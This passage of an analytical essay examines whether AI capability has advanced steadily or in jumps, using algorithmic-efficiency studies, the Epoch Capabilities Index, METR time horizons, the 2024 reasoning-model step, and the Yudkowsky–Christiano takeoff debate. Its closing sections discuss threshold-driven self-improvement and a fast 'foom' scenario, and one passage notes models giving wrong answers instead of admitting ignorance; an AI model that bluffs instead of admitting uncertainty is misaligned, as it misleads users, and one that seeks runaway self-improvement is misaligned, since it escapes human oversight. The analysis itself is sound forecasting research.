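The 3,360-fold total depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which the team applies them. Small errors in the measured slopes grow over that distance. When the team changed the gap between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of it.

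Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from the Transformer itself differently, at a factor of 7.2 (95 per cent range 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Their figure hardly changes with scale, rising from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. But their formula used the same slopes for Transformers and older networks, so they could not have detected a gap that widens with scale. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence that the gap widens, though they cannot establish that it reaches 352.

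The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years working out how best to enlarge Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Other errors understate the gains from better algorithms. They counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites later work that puts the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold and finds that it rises with compute.

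### How much of the gain is secret

A new method gives one developer a lead only if its competitors lack it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for such private advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It splits each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, into three parts reflecting the model's training compute, release date and developer, and a fourth part that those factors don't explain.

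Over the period, progress common to the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Differences between companies were much larger. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for company and release date, the main developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

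At the frontier, however, compute mattered much more than any of this. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. That increase alone would have produced more than the observed rise in score. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's. Secret methods made the most difference in small, cheap models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, with proprietary and shared techniques contributing about equally.

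On this evidence, the leaders of those years owed their position mainly to compute, which outsiders have some chance of measuring. The study is much less informative about a sudden private breakthrough. It treats each company's advantage as constant over the whole period, so it would leave the effect of a method discovered halfway through mostly unexplained. It also relies on outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models, and it leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer.

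Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by pairing a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections of those years. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han caution that selecting data carefully helps small models most, because large ones can train on plenty of poor text without harm. Choosing data well still gets more from the same compute, and a company can keep its choices secret.

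### Why the same discovery would arrive faster today

The Transformer's gain grows with compute, so developers got it gradually, as they bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the gain was already 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, but Ho and colleagues think it unlikely that early researchers trained language models on very large amounts of compute.

A comparable method found now could run on a large existing stock of chips. Forethought argues that a method that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if it were found later, when training runs were larger. If nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM about 100-fold that year.

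The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a method has a gain of 10 at 10²⁰ operations, and the gain grows as compute to the power 0.2, somewhat more slowly than the Transformer's. Moving to 10²⁷ operations multiplies compute by 10⁷ and the gain by (10⁷)⁰·², or about 25, so the gain becomes about 250, equal to 3.9 years of compute growth. If developers had discovered the method when their largest runs used 10²⁰ operations, they would have got the rest of that gain gradually, over the roughly 11 years that compute takes to grow by 10⁷. If they discover it when their largest runs use 10²⁷, they get the full gain in the first full-sized training run.

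The 250-fold saving in compute applies if the new method is used only to reach the old level of performance. A developer in a race would more likely use as much compute as before and get a better model. In the toy case, 10²⁷ operations with the new method match 10³⁰ with the old one, a thousandfold gain equivalent to 4.9 years of compute growth.

Even a rival that obtained the method immediately could fall further behind. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could achieve only as much as about 5.6 × 10²⁸ operations of the old method would, so a tenfold gap in chips would become an 18-fold gap in what those chips can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude from the historical record that developers with large compute budgets gained far more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

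The toy case is weak because somebody should have found such a method already. A tenfold gain at 10²⁰ operations would be hard to miss, and Forethought argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent methods steadily more obvious. If researchers notice each method soon after it becomes useful, its gain will usually still be modest, and very large jumps will be rare. Epoch AI's author likewise suspects that huge gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them.

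A more plausible candidate is a method that starts out worse than its competitors. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that reduce performance in small experiments but improve it in large ones. Suppose such a method needed twice as much compute as the old one at 10²⁰ operations, but gained on it with scale as quickly as the Transformer gained on the LSTM. By 10²⁷ operations, it would be 46 times as efficient as the old method. Researchers who tested it only in small experiments would have rejected it, particularly if they compared it with an established method that had been tuned for years. Only developers able to afford large experiments could discover that it was better at scale.

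### What delays a breakthrough

A new network design usually cannot reuse the weights of an old one, so the developer has to train another model from scratch. The larger the breakthrough, the less time this takes. If the developer's last major training run took 100 days, a method 250 times as efficient could match the result in about ten hours, while one twice as efficient would need 50 days.

Those times assume the developer already knows how to use the method, which may take longer to learn than the training itself. Every design has settings, such as how strongly to adjust the weights at each step and how much text to process at once, and the best values change as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to enlarge Transformers trained with an older rule for adjusting the weights once the batches of text exceeded a certain size. The recommendation to put most new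 compute into bigger models stood for two years before the Chinchilla work corrected it, even though some of the field's best-funded laboratories had strong reasons to get it right.

Large training runs also fail in ways that small ones do not. Patel and Han describe training signals that explode or vanish, memory that runs out and processors that sit idle waiting for data. They argue that much research on model design helped mainly by removing such obstacles, so that developers could use more compute at all. Ordinary measurements of compute-equivalent gain miss this contribution because they compare successful training runs.

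The choice of data may need to change too. Strict filtering leaves less text to train on, and Patel and Han note that repeating a small collection dozens of times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality. A new method that uses data differently might need a different balance between quality and quantity, which the developer would have to find by experiment.

Full-scale tests are expensive, but small ones cannot replace them. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, is quoted by Epoch AI as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer with a promising result in a small model must therefore decide whether to risk a large share of its compute on it. After the initial training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A method that works on an existing model, such as the training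 behind reasoning models, avoids some of these delays because the developer can keep the model's weights.

### When a breakthrough in principle changes little in practice

A discovery can overturn the theory of a field without making much practical difference to computing. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and for decades nobody had improved on it by more than a slowly growing factor. Computer scientists came to assume that no method could lower the exponent, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

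In October 2026 that assumption proved false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of 10⁹ raised to the power 0.0008, or about 1.017, which is a saving of under 2 per cent. That figure ignores constants, the fixed multipliers that such formulas leave out, which could easily make the new method slower on any list that a real computer would handle.

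A September 2026 result on multiplying whole numbers saves even less, though Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists it as a breakthrough. It lowers the exponent of a logarithm in the running time by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵, which is too little to matter for any number that anyone could write down.

The 3SUM result is less reassuring in other respects. It built on techniques from 1981 and 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. A valuable combination of known ideas can evidently go unnoticed for more than 40 years, even when experts are looking for it. The discovery also improved algorithms for many problems at once, including finding the shortest routes through a network and comparing the structures of RNA molecules, because theorists had already shown how to convert one problem into another.

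Improvements followed within weeks. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different solution in about five pages. By November, *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (2026) could draw on a computer-checked exponent of about 1.9203. For a billion numbers, again ignoring constants, that exponent cuts the work by roughly 80 per cent, up from under 2 per cent less than two months earlier. Mathematicians can check a better exponent with a proof, but an AI developer has to train a large model to find out whether a better training method works.

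## Whether machine learning has advanced steadily or in jumps

To check whether AI has progressed steadily, researchers need a measure of general capability that covers several years. A single benchmark, or standard test, rarely stays useful that long. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score too close to the maximum for the scores to distinguish them. Two measures cover longer periods. One combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the other tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete.

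### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. Epoch's software adjusts all these numbers together until they match the known results as closely as possible. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = steepness × (capability − difficulty)**

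On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50 per cent, a model at 150 would score 88 per cent, and a model at 160 would score 98 per cent. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points to the score, but the second adds only ten, which is why a saturated benchmark makes progress look slower than it is. The index avoids this by adding harder benchmarks. Old and new benchmarks fit on one scale as long as some models have been tested on both.

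Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The choice of scale doesn't affect the size of a jump measured in years, because the jump and the earlier rate use the same units. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could do.

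Epoch AI lists several weaknesses of its index. Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. A model that is brilliant in one field and ordinary elsewhere gets a low score. Epoch also recalculates all the scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has retested it.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of extra AI capability, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. A straight line on a chart therefore doesn't prove that capability rose at a constant rate. The objection is most serious for comparisons across many years and less so for a step between two neighbouring models, because any gradual distortion would stretch nearby parts of the scale by similar amounts.

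### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR times people on each task and runs the model on it about eight times. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

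The tasks in that study ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all of them involved software engineering or research. The human times are also uncertain, because some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but individual models' horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore more reliable for the frontier's rate of progress than for a single model's horizon, where a jump would appear.

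Equal steps in the time horizon may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

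METR's figures, which Epoch AI reproduces, put the time horizon of GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and that of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 minutes. The horizon doubled about every eight months over that period, almost entirely within the range where Fithian found little change in difficulty. It then doubled every four months, reaching almost five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, through a range where each doubling takes more ability. On his analysis, the models' underlying ability accelerated more than the time horizon did.

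### Epoch's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether progress has sped up, using both measures and two indexes of its own. One index is built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each of the four measures. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, which allowed for a jump and a change of slope. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date best fit the data. The other five were accelerating curves, ranging from one that steepens very gradually to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

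A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, even if it has only matched random variation. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, a method called cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's prediction errors for later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and the main findings held in all four.

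The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index gave strong evidence that progress had sped up. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch notes that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

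The evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a jump. On each individual measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, did about as well as the two lines. The two lines also depend on knowing which models belong to the new type, and a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

Whether an analysis finds a jump can depend on the curve it fits. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two lines to the ECI but required them to meet, which ruled out a jump. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with progress rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90 per cent interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The later analysis allowed for a jump and found one, and both analyses found that the pace had roughly doubled.

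### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again.

Developers teach models to reason in writing through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Longer reasoning then makes it worthwhile to use more compute on each question. Epoch points out that written reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning and greater use of compute when answering all arrived within a few months of each other. Each makes the others more useful, so developers had good reason to adopt them together, and we cannot separate their effects using benchmark results.

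Part of the jump in September 2024 may therefore have come from more compute rather than a new algorithm. A model that uses 50 times as much compute on a question may do better partly for that reason, even if its training has not made it more efficient.

The gains may also be narrower than the headline figures suggest, because the three measures that sped up lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch cautions that AI may not have improved as quickly at work whose quality is harder to check.

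### The size of the September 2024 step

In the version of the index that Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1-mini scores 136.6 and the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 130.0. The straight line through the record-setting models without reasoning rises by 6.4 points a year, so the 6.6-point gap is slightly more than a year of progress. o1-mini came out less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about ten months earlier than that rate would predict.

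That figure takes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its starting point. Other reasonable baselines give different answers:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Expected score on 12 September 2024 | How far ahead o1-mini was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's line for models without reasoning | 6.4 | 132.6 | 8 months |
| Previous best, rising at the rate of that line | 6.4 | 131.5 | 10 months |
| Previous best, rising at the rate before the April 2024 bend | 8.3 | 131.9 | 7 months |
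| Previous best, rising at the average rate since GPT-4 | 3.0 | 130.7 | 24 months |

The last row is closest to what someone could have calculated in September 2024 from the leading models of the previous 18 months. Epoch's line includes models released as late as February 2025, which make the earlier trend look steeper. A step that now looks like eight months could reasonably have looked like two years then.

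The 90 per cent interval for o1-mini's score is wide, running from 133.0 to 138.0, which would put the model anywhere from under one month to ten months ahead of Epoch's trend line. Its score also falls within the range of 127.3 to 137.7 that Epoch would have expected for the next record-setting model without reasoning. On this evidence alone, o1-mini could have been an unusually good model on the old trend.

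The full version of o1, released that December, removed most of the doubt. It scored 142.7, about 16 months ahead of the old trend, and even the bottom of its interval was higher than that trend would plausibly have allowed. Models without reasoning continued to improve more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, scored only one point more than o1-mini had five months earlier.

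The reasoning models then gained about 14 points a year, and this faster rate soon mattered more than the initial jump. In September 2024 the new trend line started 4.7 points above the old one. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the old one would have been, a gap equal to almost three years of progress at the old rate. The initial jump accounted for about a quarter of that gap. A government that dismissed o1-mini as a few months of good luck would have been roughly right about the model but would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years.

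METR's data show no jump that September. The time horizon of o1-preview was 22 minutes, compared with 19 for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At one doubling every seven months, that gain would take less than two months, and nearly three had passed. Both measures show progress speeding up after 2024, but only the other one shows it beginning with a jump.

### GPT-4 and the year that followed

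GPT-4, which many people remember as a leap, was slightly below trend on Epoch's longer series, which goes back to 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it scores 125.8. The previous best, GPT-3.5, dates from March 2022 and scores 118.6. The gain was therefore 7.2 points in a year, when the trend at the time was 8.3 points a year.

The advance looked like a leap because nobody had set a new record for 12 months, and then most of a year's progress appeared in one day. After that the index barely moved until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took the lead by less than a point. The record rises in steps, even though a trend line drawn through it is smooth. By AI Impacts' definition, such a return to trend is not a jump.

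The time horizon gives a similar result over a longer period. METR's figures are 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, GPT-4 made about 22 months of progress at the trend rate in 12 months, so it came ten months early. But measured from GPT-3, released in May 2020, GPT-4 made 36 months of progress in 34 months, so GPT-3.5 had fallen behind the trend and GPT-4 caught up.

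These early figures can't rule out a real jump. Few benchmarks cover the models from 2022, and Epoch's intervals are 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. The true difference could be anywhere from zero to more than two years of progress.

### The candidates of 2026

Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set new records on the ECI. All scored within 2.2 points of Epoch's straight line, a gap equal to about two months of progress at the new rate. The model furthest above the line was o1. Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so they were bound to fall somewhat close to it, but there is no sign of a second break before the summer of 2026.

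Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, is the hardest case to judge. Epoch's public index has no score for it, and Anthropic used its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in a set of online notes about the model, that version drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. The two sets of scores are not comparable because too few results link the internal tests to the public ones.

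An apparent jump on such an index could arise because Anthropic found a better method, because it trained a larger model and the gain came from compute, or because its internal tests matched what it had trained the model to do. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay treats Mythos as having replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models, and interprets the internal scores as a substantial jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The scores come from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed models on it was a Mythos model. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report. The public evidence cannot establish either the size of the jump or its cause.

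A jump by one developer may barely raise the overall record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 on the public index, nearly five points above Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier. That gain was a clear step for Anthropic's public models and equals about four months of progress at the frontier's pace. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April, so Fable 5 raised the overall record by less than a point and was half a point above the line.

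No model set another record for the rest of the summer, and by mid-August the frontier was two points below Epoch's trend line. Lee then reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line, extended to early September, gives 165.5, so on these figures GPT-6 Astra was on trend. Lee also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, one point higher than in Epoch's 1 September data, a difference that recalculation alone can cause.

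*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models topped the index by November. A rising trend produces a new record every few months, so a record is not evidence of a jump. The trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90 per cent interval of 164.5 to 174. A model would have to score above 174 to exceed that range, and about 182 to be a year ahead. A score a few points above the line would represent a few months of progress, less than the step of September 2024.

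### How a smooth index can hide a jump

Jumps in separate skills can average out to a smooth index, as with the linear programming software. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests, and the score on each test jumps from 10 per cent to 90 per cent in a single release. If two scores jump each month for 20 months, the index rises by exactly four points a month. The ECI's calculation is more elaborate but has a similar effect, because it treats an unexpected result on one benchmark mostly as scatter around a model's general level.

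GPT-6 Astra was on trend overall, but it sharply reduced one fault. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. This "hallucination rate" fell from 92 per cent to 51 per cent in one release, while accuracy rose only modestly.

Skills also advance at different speeds within one model. Lee scores GPT-6 Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where it was behind Claude Fable 5.1. Similarly, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 professional fields but found it weak at software engineering. If a rival mainly fears AI that can break into computer networks or carry out AI research, it needs a separate trend for that skill, because either skill could jump while the ECI rises steadily.

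### Forecasters caught out

In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon of any model and could do tasks of about five hours. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that month how long the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours, and she gave an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In early March Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

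The ECI had barely moved. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February, and the better of the two was about a point below Epoch's line. Cotra had mainly underestimated the slope, and her error would have been just as large if progress had been perfectly smooth. She started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly under 20 hours by December, and raised her guess a little in case the pace had quickened. A doubling every four months, the previous year's pace, would have taken the horizon from five hours to about 49.

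Measurement error added to the surprise. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so its horizon might have been barely longer than its predecessor's or 13 times as long. Cotra then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. By November, METR's estimate for the latest models was about a working week, near the top of the range she gave in January but well short of her revised guess. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, however.

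Forecasters who expect a jump can also be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw reasonably strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps bringing an eight-hour horizon by August. When GPT-5 came out that month, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than before but had included no very large jumps. Developers had by then greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but these large increases in inputs had sped up progress without producing a jump.

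### Why a jump is becoming harder to measure

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities that matter for AI research were advancing quickly and getting harder to measure. The exponential trend had continued, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months.

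Longer tasks are harder to calibrate. Cotra explains that METR's earlier set had few very long tasks, that the times people would need for them were often estimates, and that the best models could already do nearly all of them. METR revised the set in January. METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new figures fell within the old error bars. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

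The uncertainty is now large compared with the jumps a rival would want to detect. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of more than 12, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 13 months of progress. This measurement would not reveal a model that was half a year ahead of the trend. The ECI is more precise, but its interval for Fable 5 is still more than five months wide.

Another difficulty is that much valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong likewise found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard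 for its own employees on real work tasks.

Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios partly reflect differences between the companies' tasks and METR's, but they suggest that a sudden gain on benchmarks need not bring an equal gain in a laboratory's real work. Models' judgement could also improve suddenly without anyone recognising the jump, because there is no record of it going back to 2019 to compare against.

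### How steady the record has been

On the available measures, the first premise, that machine learning has advanced steadily, is mostly true. Overall capability followed a nearly straight line for long periods, then a steeper one after the break in 2024. The largest jump supported by the data came with reasoning models, and was equal to about eight to ten months of progress with o1-mini and 16 months by the time of o1. No jump in the record comes close to those AI Impacts found in explosives, telegraphy and superconductors, which were equal to a century or more of progress.

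However, AI could hardly have shown a substantial jump by that test. AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial only if it equals at least ten years of progress, or 64 ECI points at the rate before reasoning models. The frontier rose by 36 points in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Even if that whole gain had come at once, it would have equaled less than six years of progress.

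## Whether the past record can be projected forward

Relying on early warning assumes that recent trends will continue steadily through the period in which a lead could become decisive. That is easier to believe if something keeps AI progress steady. Paul Christiano thinks competition does, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, disagrees.

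### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Yudkowsky first had this argument in 2008, with the economist Robin Hanson. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Christiano later took over Hanson's side with a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a version that is slower, less reliable or more expensive is usually easier to make. If many people are trying, and the worse version is worth almost as much, somebody will make it first.

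The "slow" takeoff Christiano predicted would still involve rapid economic growth. He defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today.

Christiano considered nuclear weapons the best historical counterexample to gradual progress, but thought they had unusual causes. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. AI has no known gap of that kind. His argument also explains why large jumps tend to occur in areas where few people were working, since nobody has built the intermediate versions.

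Gradualists also cite AI revenue. Suppose the sudden view implies that AI could be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year just before takeoff, with each tenfold step equally likely. Gradualists expect it to be earning at least $10 trillion by then. Generative AI now earns well over $10 billion a year, which rules out the lower half of the range. This halves the odds of the sudden view relative to the gradual one, if the evenly spread range fairly describes what proponents of the sudden view believed.

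The argument is weakest for technologies where a slightly worse version is much less useful. An aircraft with a range of 1,500 miles could not cross 1,600 miles of ocean. Likewise, an AI that can do nine-tenths of a research project may save some labour, while the project's speed still depends on the people who do the rest.

### Evolution and thresholds

Yudkowsky's main example of a small change with a large effect is human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, but humans have since developed farming and travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have not come close to either. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in design, or a larger version of the same design, can produce an enormous gain in ability.

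Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for scientific ability. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, but once ancestral humans could pass on knowledge, the same abilities became valuable and improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, reward useful abilities at every stage, so they should find the intermediate versions that evolution skipped.

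This answer works only if developers know which abilities and methods to pursue. Yudkowsky thinks they often don't. The late discovery of the Chinchilla rule supports his view, though the delay was only two years.

His other argument concerns thresholds, and uses the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each neutron in a reactor produces *k* new ones on average. One starting neutron then leads to a total of

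**1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1**

If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction produces an average of *k* more, a single neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons, including itself, when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is above 1, the total keeps growing until something stops the reaction. AI research might work similarly. If each improvement made by AI led to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, the improvements would die out, but if it led to slightly more than one, they would keep growing until something stopped them.

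Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. They measured the neutrons as they added layers, and closely predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. A threshold therefore doesn't have to surprise people who are measuring the right quantity. Yudkowsky replies that people usually discover which quantity was the right one afterwards, when it is easy to fit a smooth curve to the data.

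### What the two sides' predictions have shown

In 2021, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to settle the matter with forecasts. He argued that someone who expects progress to follow trend lines should be less surprised than Yudkowsky by most events, and that forecasts on many questions would show who was the better forecaster.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16 per cent. Christiano first said less than 4 per cent, then raised his estimate to 8 per cent after looking at past problems. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. Because Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was twice Christiano's final estimate, the result should double the odds that Yudkowsky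 has the better picture of the world.

A doubling is modest evidence, and it concerns a single skill. The frontier's overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend line that summer, as Christiano's view would predict. More bets would have helped settle the disagreement only slowly. Suppose the two had disagreed on eight independent questions, with the gradualist giving each surprise a 4 per cent chance and the other giving it 12 per cent. If no surprise happened, the odds would move by a factor of two towards the gradualist. If exactly one happened, they would move by a factor of 1.6 the other way. People who disagree about rare events can therefore follow the same field for years and still disagree.

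### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks the trend lines follow the wrong technology. In Shapira's interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he argues that large language models will level off before they become truly dangerous. He expects the danger to come from "brain-like" AI, which would use actor-critic reinforcement learning. One part of the system chooses actions while another estimates how well things are going, and the system learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened.

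Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revives a scenario common in discussions of AI a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. He takes the human brain as evidence that an algorithm this powerful exists, since a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years of research. A hundred researchers could do that work in under four months.

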